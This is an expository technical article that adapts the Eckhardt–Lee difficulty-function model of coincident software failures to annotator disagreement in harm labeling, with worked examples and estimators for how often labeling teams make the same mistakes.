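# Annotator disagreement as a measure of difficulty in harm labeling

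## What is a difficulty function, and why apply one to harm labels?

Harm labeling means marking pieces of text as harmful or safe. Each piece, called an *item*, may be a comment on a news site, a chatbot prompt, or a whole conversation between a person and an AI system. The person who marks it is an *annotator*. Developers use the labels to train filters that block harmful content, to train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and to check whether these safeguards work.

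Nearly all annotators will give a plain death threat the same label, but they may disagree on a sarcastic remark about a religious group. The pattern of agreement gives some indication of which items are hard to label correctly, and so of how often two people, or two groups, will get the same item wrong. The mathematics for this comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, engineers wanted to know how often separately written programs would fail together. They used what later writers called a difficulty function, which gives, for each input a program might receive, the probability that a randomly chosen program gets it wrong.

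### Two teams and the same mistake

Any single annotator can make a mistake, so developers commonly collect several labels for an item and combine them, usually by majority vote. A *labeling team* is a group of annotators whose labels for an item are combined into one. To count errors, developers need a *reference label*, which is a label they treat as correct, such as an expert's verdict. People may still dispute the reference label.

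A developer might hire two separate teams to check labels or to provide redundancy. To check labels, the developer has both teams label the same items, accepts the labels on which they agree, and has an expert look at the items on which they differ. For redundancy, the developer trains a separate safeguard on each team's labels and blocks a message if either safeguard flags it.

Both plans depend on the teams making their mistakes on different items. Suppose each team mislabels 5% of items. If the teams' errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of items, or one in 400. If their errors fall on the same items, both are wrong on 5%, and the second team adds nothing. A *coincident error* occurs when two annotators, or two teams, both mislabel the same item. The developer wants to know the rate of coincident errors, which could lie anywhere between these two figures or, conceivably, below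 0.25%.

Coincident errors are especially damaging when there are only two labels. If both teams mislabel an item, they must have chosen the same wrong label, so the comparison shows agreement and the item never reaches the expert. Coincident errors also weaken redundant safeguards. If both teams tend to mark veiled threats as safe, both safeguards train on veiled threats labeled safe, and both are likely to let such threats through. The problem is slightly less severe in software, because two programs that fail on the same input may produce different wrong outputs, which a comparison can catch.

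### The Eckhardt–Lee model

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on every input, and the majority output is used. The method is appealing because if two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. In the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out when failure rates can validly be multiplied this way.

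Eckhardt and Lee's model contains two random draws, one of a program and one of an input. Nobody knows in advance which program a team will write, so they treat it as a random selection from the population of programs that programmers might produce for the given specification. Inputs arrive according to a *usage distribution*, Q, which gives the probability of each kind of input where the program will run. Nothing else is random, so a finished program either always handles a particular input correctly or never does.

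Let θ(x) be the proportion of programs in the whole population that fail on a given input x. If θ(x) = 0.7, seven programs in ten fail on x. Eckhardt and Lee, who introduced this notation, call θ(x) the "intensity of coincident errors". Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) call it the difficulty function in their review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*, and that name fits labeling better. The average of θ(x) over all inputs, weighted by their probability under Q, is E[θ], the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input.

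Suppose next that two teams work without any contact, so that their programs are two separate draws from the population. For a given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), and the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of the other:

P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

This is independence for a given input, and it is a generous assumption. Littlewood and colleagues remark that even advocates of separately written software might regard it as an ideal out of reach. The user of the system, however, does not know which input will come next. The probability that matters is the average of θ(x)² over the usage distribution:

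P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The second equality follows from the definition of variance. An engineer who multiplied the two failure rates would get (E[θ])². This understates the true probability of joint failure by exactly Var(θ), which measures how much difficulty varies from input to input and is never negative.

It may seem odd that two programs can be independent on every single input and yet dependent overall. The explanation lies in what a failure reveals. Someone who knows the input learns nothing about the second program from seeing the first one fail. Someone who does not know the input learns that it was probably a hard one, and should therefore expect the second program to fail more often than usual. Dividing the joint probability by E[θ] puts a number on this:

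P(second fails, given that the first failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]

In an example from Eckhardt and Lee, two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The conditions are equally likely, and both coins are always under the same one. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. Neither coin influences the other, and the difference of 0.01 is the variance of the tails probability across the two conditions.

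The formula implies that programs fail independently only if Var(θ) = 0, which means that every input is equally difficult (apart from inputs that never occur). Eckhardt and Lee prove this for any number of versions and think the condition is unlikely to hold in most applications. Difficulty already varies if most inputs cause no failures and a few inputs make a few programs fail. They also warn that low failure rates do not imply independence, since even highly reliable programs can have nearly all their failures on the same inputs.

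The result is about averages over pairs of programs. Two particular programs may never fail on the same input, but that doesn't refute the model, just as two heads in two tosses don't show that a coin is biased.

### A worked example

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with a task that has five possible inputs and four possible programs, which teams produce with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The difficulty of an input is the total probability of the programs that fail on it. For example, the second and third programs fail on the third input, so its difficulty is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The last two columns below show the products used to calculate the two averages.

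| Input | Q(x) | θ(x) | Q(x)·θ(x) | Q(x)·θ(x)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| x₃ | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.00144 |
| x₄ | 0.0045 | 0.7 | 0.00315 | 0.002205 |
| x₅ | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.000045 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If programs failed independently, two of them would fail on the same input with probability 0.0058² = 0.0000336, or about once in 30,000 inputs. They actually do so with probability 0.0037, or about once in 270 inputs, which is 110 times as often. When the first program fails, the second also fails with probability 0.0037/0.0058, or 64%.

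Almost all of this excess comes from the gap in difficulty between the easy input and the four hard ones. The differences among the hard inputs matter much less. If all four had the same difficulty, 0.58, the joint failure probability would still be 0.0034. The overall failure rate is also a poor guide to how often the programs fail together. If the system received hard inputs half as often, the failure rate would fall to 0.0029 and the joint failure rate to 0.00185, but the second program would still fail in 64% of the cases where the first one fails. The same arithmetic would apply to a stream of comments in which nearly all are obviously harmless.

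### Evidence from programs

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million more cases and compared every output with that of a trusted reference program.

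Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. Yet more than one version failed on 1,255 cases, and eight failed on each of two of those cases. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) recomputes how many such cases would be expected if the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, and gets about 127. Knight and Leveson reported that their count was 100.51 standard deviations from the expected number, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

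Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. A programmer can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed whenever the second did. Four programmers also compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. Each of their versions failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but the mistake made more than one version fail on only eight inputs. People can share a misconception without failing on the same inputs, and the Eckhardt–Lee formula takes into account only which inputs cause failures.

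*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) recounts critics' objection that the programmers were students, not professional developers. Knight and Leveson had a partial answer, since the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. Bishop also considers the task "something of a 'worst case'", because the missile specification combines many conditions with a logical "or". A wrongly computed condition often makes no difference to the result, because some other condition is true anyway. Errors surface only on inputs where the other conditions are false, and these are the same inputs for every version. This is a reason not to assume the effect would be as large on other tasks, but it does not count against the model, in which θ(x) may vary for any reason. An input can be "difficult" because people find it confusing, or because the structure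 of the task exposes mistakes there and hides them elsewhere.

Littlewood and colleagues report that redundancy still helped. Majority-voting systems built from three of the Knight–Leveson programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, though some were less reliable than the best single programs. This mixed result is what the model predicts, with a real gain in reliability that is much smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently.

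Two studies from 2026 replaced human programmers with AI systems. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to coding agents, which write and test programs on their own, in 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Out of a million inputs, two or more programs failed on 429, against 115 expected if failures were independent. The ratio of observed to expected is lower than in 1986, but a single bad version that failed 10,469 times inflates the expected count, contributing about 85 of the 115. Many agents made the same geometrical error, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

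In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) went beyond a single specification by prompting twelve language models directly, without coding agents, to write programs for 224 problems. The researchers ran the tests themselves. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of programs written for a problem failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. Majority voting among five programs achieved 0.44 of the reliability gain expected if failures were independent, and only 0.24 when all five programs came from the same model. Variation in difficulty therefore seems to be a property of tasks in general, rather than something specific to student programmers in 1984. The gain from voting also depends on whether the versions come from one source or several.

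Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs from different sources. Suppose the two programs come from two populations, A and B, because the teams use different languages, methods or training. Each population has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and the probability of joint failure becomes E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). The covariance is large when the same inputs are hard for both populations and small when different inputs are hard for each. It can also be negative, in which case two programs fail together less often than independence would predict. If the two populations are the same, the covariance equals the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. Littlewood and colleagues regard that as the most pessimistic case, for given failure rates, since any two teams will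 differ in some way that affects their mistakes. They also think nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. For labeling, A and B might be teams from two different countries, or a team of trained specialists and one of ordinary users.

### From programs to labels

Eckhardt and Lee's model is seriously limited as a tool for predicting the reliability of an actual system because, as Littlewood and colleagues state, its central quantity, θ(x), can hardly ever be estimated. To find θ(x) for one input, an engineer would need many independently written programs to run on it. Knight and Leveson's students reported spending an average of about 48 hours each on reading the specification, designing, debugging and testing. Their 27 programs therefore took some 1,300 hours of work, and they give only a rough estimate of the difficulty of any one input. No commercial project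 pays for 27 versions of its software to learn how well two of them would do. Coding agents have made versions cheaper, but for most of the model's history people used it as an argument against assuming independence, and had no numbers to put into it outside a few experiments.

Harm labeling has the same structure, but another "version" of the answer to an item costs much less, because a developer gets one by asking another person to read the item and label it. The terms correspond as follows.

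| Software | Harm labeling |
|---|---|
| Input x | Item x |
| Version of the program | Annotator, or a team with its combined label |
| Population of possible programs | Pool of possible annotators, working under the same instructions |
| Failure | Wrong label |
| Trusted reference program | Reference label |
| Usage distribution Q | How often each kind of item occurs where the labels, or the safeguards trained on them, are in use |

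The *difficulty* θ(x) of an item is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator mislabels it, relative to the reference label. Its average over items is the *error rate*, e. If two annotators are drawn independently from the same pool, the probability that both mislabel a random item is e² + Var(θ). The same formula applies to two teams if θ is replaced by the probability that a team's majority is wrong.

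If 100 annotators label a comment and 30 disagree with the reference label, the estimate of θ for that comment is 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.05. The drawback is that annotators have to read every item. A program can run on a million inputs with almost no extra effort, so the software experiments had few versions and a great many inputs. With a fixed labeling budget, collecting many labels per item means covering fewer items, which matters because the variance in the formula is taken across items.

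Another difference is that a program always gives the same answer to the same input, while a person may call the same comment harmful in the morning and safe in the afternoon. θ(x) then averages over variation within each person as well as across people. The same derivation holds, because labels from two separately drawn annotators are still independent for a given item.

All annotators in a pool usually work from one set of guidelines, much as all the programmers worked from one specification. If the guidelines are misleading about some kind of item, θ(x) is high for every item of that kind, and hiring more annotators from the same pool will not lower it. Two teams with the same guidelines share that part of their difficulty function even if the developer keeps them carefully apart. If the teams had different guidelines, Littlewood and Miller's model would apply, and the covariance between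 their difficulty functions might be smaller, provided that both teams were still answering the same question.

The analogy is weakest for the reference label. Knight and Leveson had a reference program that had already passed several million test cases, and anyone could check it against a specification. A comment has no such specification. Repeated labeling alone gives only the share of annotators who call an item harmful, and someone must decide which answer is right before that share can serve as an estimate of difficulty.

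## What does disagreement between annotators say about their errors?

If many people label the same item x, their answers give an estimate of its *harm share*, p(x), the probability that a randomly drawn annotator labels it harmful. The item's difficulty, θ(x), is the probability that such an annotator labels it wrongly, so it also depends on the reference label. If the reference label is "harmful", the annotators who answer "safe" are wrong, so θ(x) = 1 − p(x). If it is "safe", θ(x) = p(x). Suppose 90 of 100 annotators mark a comment as harmful. The same 100 labels give a difficulty of about 0.1 if the reference label is "harmful" and about 0.9 if it is "safe".

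### Disagreement on a single item

Two annotators disagree on an item if the first answers "harmful" and the second "safe", or the other way round. Each of these outcomes has probability p(1 − p), so

P(two annotators disagree on x) = 2p(1 − p) = 2θ(1 − θ)

How often two annotators disagree about an item depends only on how the pool splits. If 90% of the pool gives the same label, two annotators will disagree 18% of the time, whether that label is right or wrong. Disagreement reaches its maximum of 50% when the pool splits evenly and falls to zero when everyone gives the same answer. If a comment contains a coded insult that none of the annotators knows, they will all mark it safe, and it will look easy. Disagreement therefore ranks items by difficulty only if the majority is right about all of them.

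Hiring more annotators gives a more precise p(x) but doesn't help choose between θ and 1 − θ. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove a general version of this for AI agents that screen documents before a human assessor sees them. In their model, the agents' outputs depend on the right answer only through what the agents all perceive in the document, so the right answers can change while the pattern of outputs stays the same. If the shared perceptions fully determine the consensus, its accuracy can be anything from 0 to 100%, however many agents take part.

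Some statistical methods produce error rates from labels alone. The best known, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, infers hidden classes of items that would explain the annotators' answers and estimates how often each annotator's label differs from the item's class. Chang and Zhang point out that treating the hidden class as the truth is an assumption that cannot be tested using the method's outputs. If every annotator misses the coded insults, the method will put those comments in the same class as the harmless ones.

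Annotators sometimes all contradict the reference label on the same item. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 language models answered inference problems from three datasets, and all 32 contradicted the human reference label on 38 items in the first, 8 in the second and 4 in the third. If the models' errors were independent, multiplying their individual error rates would give the expected number of such items, which is far below one. The third dataset offers only two answers, so the models must all have given the same one on its 4 items, and anyone who saw only their answers would have counted those items among the easiest. The other two datasets offer three answers, so the models may have split between two wrong ones there. The human label may be wrong in some cases, and the models' answers can't settle whether it is.

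### From the disagreement rate to coincident errors

The *disagreement rate*, D, is the probability that two randomly drawn annotators give different labels to a randomly drawn item. When there are only two possible labels, the annotators differ exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If both are right, they have both given the reference label, and if both are wrong, they have both given the other one. Adding their error rates therefore counts each lone error once and each coincident error twice:

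2e = D + 2 × P(both wrong)

P(both wrong) = e − D/2

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derive the same relation for a pair of classifiers with different error rates. It follows from counting errors alone, so it holds even if the annotators copy from each other. It requires binary labels, because with three or more labels two people can both be wrong and still disagree.

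Suppose D is 12%, a realistic figure. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models as annotators on BeaverTails, a 2023 collection of questions and chatbot answers with safety labels, and each pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the samples. According to the paper, human annotators would probably disagree more.

With D at 12%, the coincident error rate is e − 6%. The Eckhardt–Lee model narrows the range of e slightly, because it puts the coincident error rate at e² + Var(θ), which cannot be less than e². Solving e − D/2 ≥ e² gives a minimum e of (1 − √(1 − 2D))/2, or 6.4%, and a maximum of 93.6%. At the maximum, the pool would be wrong about nearly everything.

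| Error rate, e | Both wrong, e − D/2 | Both wrong if errors were independent, e² | Second wrong, given that the first is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 4% | 1% | 40% |
| 20% | 14% | 4% | 70% |

A pair of annotators who make the same mistake on about one item in 240 can have the same disagreement rate as a pair who do so on one item in seven. The disagreement rate, D, determines how often exactly one annotator is wrong, so any additional errors must be ones that both annotators make on the same item.

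The error rates of 10% and 20% can even come from identical labels. If annotators split 60/40 on a quarter of the items and are unanimous on the rest, D = 0.25 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 12%. If the larger side is always right, e = 0.25 × 0.4 = 10%. If the reference label instead differs from the unanimous label on a tenth of all items, the error rate becomes 20% and the coincident error rate 14%, although the annotators' labels are the same. An error rate of 6.4%, however, requires every item to have the same 6.4% minority, which a developer could rule out by collecting a few dozen labels on each of a sample of items. Repeated labeling can show that some items are harder to agree on than others, but it cannot reveal mistakes that nearly everyone makes.

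The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula inherits the problem. Subtracting e² from e − D/2 gives

Var(θ) = e(1 − e) − D/2

which is 0.03 when e is 10% and 0.10 when e is 20%. The variance of the harm share has the same form, Var(p) = P(1 − P) − D/2, where P is the average harm share. The difference is that anyone can read P off the labels, while e depends on which labels are right.

*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) gives figures for two AI triage agents that are close to the bottom row of the table. One agent was wrong on 19.3% of 82,332 test cases and the other on 19.7%. Both were wrong on 13.4%, whereas independent errors would have given 3.8%. Exactly one agent was wrong on 12.2%, the same share that two agents with error rates of 6.5% and hardly any shared mistakes would have produced. The triage system also applied a conservative override to the agents' ratings, but it still underrated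 the danger of some cases. The agents had agreed on 90.6% of these, so a reviewer who looked only at disagreements would have missed them.

More annotators provide more agreement rates, but never enough to determine the error rates without further assumptions. Platanios and colleagues count one observable agreement rate for every group of two or more annotators, and one unknown error rate for every group of one or more, so N annotators always leave N more unknowns than equations. If the errors are independent and everyone does better than chance, three annotators are enough for an exact solution. Without independence, the method picks the solution in which errors depend on each other as little as possible, and on two real datasets its estimates came within a few percentage points of the true error rates. For harm labels, this preference leads to underestimates, because variation in difficulty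 makes errors dependent. Given two annotators with equal error rates and a D of 12%, the method would select an error rate of 6.4%, the lowest in the table.

### Where the reference label comes from

To learn e, a developer needs reference labels for at least a random sample of items. The easiest source is the pool's own majority. The difficulty of an item is then the share of annotators in the minority, min(p, 1 − p), which is at most one half. Under any reference label, θ(x) is either p or 1 − p, so the majority gives the lowest difficulty the item could have, and averaging over items gives a lower bound on e. D is the same under every reference label, so a majority reference understates the coincident error rate by the same number of percentage points as it understates e. For the example pool that splits 60/40 on a quarter of the items, majority labels give an error rate of 10% and a coincident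 error rate of 4%, whether or not the unanimous verdicts are right.

The estimate drops further if the majority is computed from only a few labels, because each annotator's own label helps determine the majority. With three annotators, at most one can be in the minority. If the whole pool splits 60/40 on an item, the average minority share among three annotators is 24%, well below the 40% expected in a large group.

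Difficulty measured against an expert's verdict can exceed one half, because an expert can contradict the whole pool. But experts make mistakes too. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked medical experts and crowd workers which relation, such as "causes" or "treats", a sentence expresses between two medical terms. The experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences. They were also far more likely than the crowd workers to mark a relation that the sentence did not state, because they knew it to be true. Experience could mislead a professional moderator in the same way, such as by making an innocent message look like the start of a familiar scam.

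The bookkeeping for two annotators also shows how an imperfect expert distorts the count. *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026), a paper on deciding when to retire stored memories, works this out for binary labels. Applied to harm labeling, it gives

measured error = annotators' true error + expert's error − 2 × P(both wrong)

The annotators' error rate, measured against an expert's labels, is too low if they share more than half of the expert's mistakes. Suppose the annotators are wrong on 10% of items and the expert on 4%. If the annotators share a quarter of the expert's mistakes, the measured error rate is 10 + 4 − 2 = 12%. If they share three quarters, it is 10 + 4 − 6 = 8%. An expert with the same background as the annotators may therefore make them look more accurate than they are. This is one reason to compare expert and crowd verdicts directly,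 which is possible with DICES, a 2023 dataset of AI conversations.

A written policy can replace an expert's personal judgment, though people still have to write and apply it. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that all reference labels result from choices of this kind, and that other choices would have produced other labels for the same data. In one case they describe, researchers trained a program to recognize 14 types of Martian terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. When the researchers merged the types into five and trained a new program, accuracy rose to 92%. Högberg and colleagues say nobody can call either set of labels the right one without knowing its purpose.

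Their example of a widely used mushroom dataset is closer to harm labeling. Its compilers put species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class, and later users cannot tell which species those were. A harm policy might similarly require annotators to mark doubtful messages as harmful. That may be a sensible precaution, but an annotator who labels a doubtful message "safe" then makes an error, even if the message would never have hurt anyone.

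### The objection from legitimate variation

All of this assumes that each item has one right label. Many researchers reject this for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. Aroyo and Welty consider the idea of a single correct interpretation a fallacy and treat disagreement as information about the item. In their medical data, annotators all agreed on a sentence that plainly called antibiotics a treatment for typhus, but disagreed on one that only hinted at this by describing the use of DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce.

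Aroyo and Welty also found that more detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality. One set of guidelines required annotators to treat locations as permanent, so they had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington based on a sentence about her going elsewhere to get away from the city.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the different answers cannot all be right. She reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. She considers other differences plausible variation, which arises because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is uncertain or several answers are correct. Reliability in the traditional sense requires labels to follow a given standard, and Plank asks which standard that would be. She acknowledges that separating errors from variation remains an open problem.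 Studies that sort disagreements by cause try to solve it.

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) make a more recent and more political version of this argument in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025. They criticize statistical models that treat annotators as noisy sensors of a single true value and so count differing views as error. The same criticism could be made of Eckhardt and Lee's model when it is applied to labels. Munir and colleagues also warn that workers in insecure jobs may, for fear of losing pay, give the answer they think the client wants, in which case a high agreement rate would reflect their working conditions more than a shared judgment.

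The strength of the objection depends on what the annotators were supposed to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive labeling, in which annotators give their own view, from prescriptive labeling, in which they apply one view set out in guidelines. They divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

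| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the annotator personally feels the post is hateful | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 6.3% |

When the question is about personal feeling, two annotators can give different answers and both be correct, because each is reporting their own feelings. The derivation of e − D/2 fails at its first step here, since disagreement no longer implies that anyone is wrong. A disagreement rate of 26.1% would put the minimum error rate at about 15%, but that figure would be meaningless for this group. Röttger and colleagues likewise write that in descriptive labeling, agreement can at best measure how subjective a task is, not how difficult it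 is or how well the annotators perform.

For prescriptive labeling, one can reply by claiming only that θ(x) is the probability that an annotator departs from a stated policy, which implies nothing about whether the policy is right about harm. Developers often need to count these departures. A filter must either block a message or let it through, and Röttger and colleagues note that a social media company needs labels that follow its own content rules even where other rules would be just as valid. If two teams both depart from those rules on the same item, the company's filter may pass a message that the company meant to block, which is a failure of the safeguard whether or not the rules are right.

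This reply works only for items that the policy settles. Annotators given only a short definition of hate speech disagreed about as often as those who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Much of the first group's disagreement probably came from questions the definition left open, so it would be unfair to count all of it as error. Littlewood and colleagues state the same condition for software, where calling an output a failure typically requires a specification complete enough to judge the output for every possible input. Even very long harm policies fall short of this. Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021, and think that fully comprehensive guidelines can only be approximated. Where the policy gives no answer, θ(x) has no value, and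 a developer would do better to count such items separately than to let a majority or a hurried expert invent a reference label for them.

The experiment measured only agreement, so it cannot show whether detailed guidelines cut errors as sharply as they cut disagreement. The annotators may have learned to apply the policy correctly, or to misread one of its clauses in the same way. If D falls and e does not, coincident errors must have increased.

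Without any agreed policy, a developer can still find out whether a second team would repeat the first team's labels. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, compare two labelings of the same items made under different conditions, for example by annotators in different cities. They take one annotator from each team and calculate how often the two disagree on the same item, d_o, and how often they would disagree if each were labeling an item picked at random, d_e. The resulting measure, cross-kappa, is 1 − d_o/d_e. For binary labels it works out as

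κₓ = 2 × Cov(p_A, p_B) / d_e

where p_A and p_B are the harm shares in the two pools. The covariance plays much the same part here as in Littlewood and Miller's formula for programs from different sources, except that harm shares have replaced difficulties, so no reference label is necessary.

Cross-kappa can be low even when the two pools are alike, because the annotators within each pool disagree a lot. Wong and colleagues correct for this by dividing cross-kappa by the geometric mean of the two pools' *inter-rater reliabilities*, which measure agreement within a pool after allowing for chance. A result near 1 means that the harm shares in the two pools rise and fall together.

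Such a result does not show that either team is right. But if the two pools have the same harm share on every item, they also have the same difficulty on every item, under any reference label. The second team is then no better as a check than another team from the first pool. A result well below 1 means that the pools read some items differently, so the second team may catch some of the first team's mistakes, though we still need a reference label to tell which team made them.

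## How is the spread of difficulty estimated from repeated labels?

The coincident error rate is the average of θ(x)² over items, but a dataset contains only a few labels per item, not θ(x) itself. If K annotators label an item and s of them contradict the reference label, the observed share of wrong labels, s/K, equals θ(x) on average, but it can be far off for any single item. An item of difficulty 0.2 gets five correct labels out of five with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, which makes its observed share of wrong labels 0. With three labels per item, this happens 51% of the time.

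### Squares and pairs

These chance deviations cancel out if one averages s/K over many items, which gives the error rate, e. They do not cancel if one squares s/K first, because squaring inflates the overestimates by more than it deflates the underestimates. The variance of s/K is θ(1 − θ)/K, so

E[(s/K)²] = θ² + θ(1 − θ)/K

For θ = 0.2 and K = 3, the last term is 0.053, which is larger than θ² (0.04). Squaring the observed shares would give a coincident error rate of 9.3% on such items, when the true rate is 4%.

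With K labels per item, the variance of the observed shares exceeds Var(θ) by D/(2K), because the average of θ(1 − θ) over items is half the disagreement rate D. In a pool with a D of 12% and an e of 10%, Var(θ) is 0.03, but the observed shares have a variance of 0.05 with three labels per item and 0.042 with five.

The remedy is to count pairs of annotators. K annotators form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and in s(s − 1)/2 of them both annotators are wrong. The share of such pairs,

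s(s − 1) / (K(K − 1))

has an average of exactly θ². With three labels it can only be 0, 1/3 or 1, none of which is a sensible estimate for a single item of difficulty 0.2. But these values occur with probabilities of 89.6%, 9.6% and 0.8%, which average out to 0.04. The average over all items estimates the coincident error rate, and subtracting e² leaves Var(θ).

For each item, the formula equals s/K minus half the share of pairs that disagree, which is e − D/2 for that item. A developer can therefore calculate D from the whole dataset and e from a smaller random sample with reference labels.

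The pair formula can be biased if the number of labels an item gets depends on the answers. Suppose a developer asks for a third label only if the first two differ. For items of difficulty 0.2, the formula then gives an average of 0.061, about 50% above the true value of 0.04. Using only the first two labels on every item removes the bias.

Lee and Eckhardt (1987), in *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions*, extend pair counting to majority votes. To estimate how often a voting system of N programs fails, they average over all possible groups of N tested programs. This estimate has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate that uses the same failure counts. For Knight and Leveson's 27 missile programs, they find that systems of three fail 19 times less often than single programs, a more exact figure than the tenfold improvement that Littlewood and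 colleagues report.

Even with 27 programs, squaring the observed share that failed on each input can overstate how often two programs fail together. In the same failure counts, exactly one program failed on 15,138 of the million inputs, and two or more failed on only 1,255. Counting the pairs that failed together gives a joint failure rate of 13 per million for two programs. Squaring the shares gives 38 per million, because every lone failure adds to the squares although it is not a joint failure.

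### What a few labels leave open

Developers usually want to know about teams rather than single annotators. The *team difficulty*, h(θ;n), is the probability that the majority of n independently drawn annotators is wrong on an item of difficulty θ. For teams of three it is

h(θ;3) = 3θ² − 2θ³

Five labels per item are enough to estimate how often one such team is wrong. If two of the five labels are wrong, three of the ten possible trios contain both, so their majority is wrong and the estimate for that item is 0.3. Estimating how often two teams are both wrong requires two trios with no member in common, and therefore at least six labels per item.

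With K labels per item, one can estimate the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^K, but nothing else about how difficulty varies. The square of h(θ;3) contains θ⁶, so an unbiased estimate for two majorities of three people requires six labels per item. For majorities of five, the highest power is θ¹⁰, and in general two majorities of n people require 2n labels per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes three to five annotators per item as common practice. That is too few to make the estimate even for two teams of three, unless one assumes something about the shape of the difficulty distribution.

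### The beta-binomial model

A convenient assumption is that difficulty follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of wrong labels on an item then has a beta-binomial distribution:

P(s wrong out of K) = C(K,s) × B(α + s, β + K − s) / B(α, β)

C(K,s) is the number of ways to choose s annotators out of K, and B is the beta function. Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed this distribution for programs that tend to fail together. Their method for predicting the reliability of a voting system can use measured failure distributions instead.

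The quickest way to fit the model is to match the error rate and the variance from the pair formula:

α + β = e(1 − e)/Var(θ) − 1  and  α = e(α + β)

If e is 10% and Var(θ) is 0.03, then α = 0.2 and β = 1.8. The alternative is maximum likelihood, which finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. It uses all the counts and can easily be applied when items have different numbers of labels.

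Once α and β are known, the model can be applied to teams of any size, including teams much larger than the number of labels per item. Any part of the result that the data don't determine comes from the assumed shape of the difficulty distribution. The table compares three difficulty distributions that all have an e of 10% and a D of 12%.

| Difficulty across items | Two annotators both wrong | Two teams of five both wrong | Items that most of the pool gets wrong |
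|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 on a quarter of items, 0 on the rest | 4% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.2, β = 1.8 | 4% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.7 on one item in 13, 0.05 on the rest | 4% | 5.4% | 7.7% |

With two labels per item, the three cases would produce the same data, but the rate at which two teams of five are both wrong differs by a factor of two. For very large teams, the rate approaches the value in the last column, because a large team nearly always gives the same answer as most of the pool.

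Five labels per item would be enough to distinguish these particular cases. All five annotators would be wrong on about 0.3% of items in the first case, 1.0% in the second and 1.3% in the third. Comparing a fitted model's predicted counts with the actual counts is therefore useful, especially for items that nearly everyone gets wrong.

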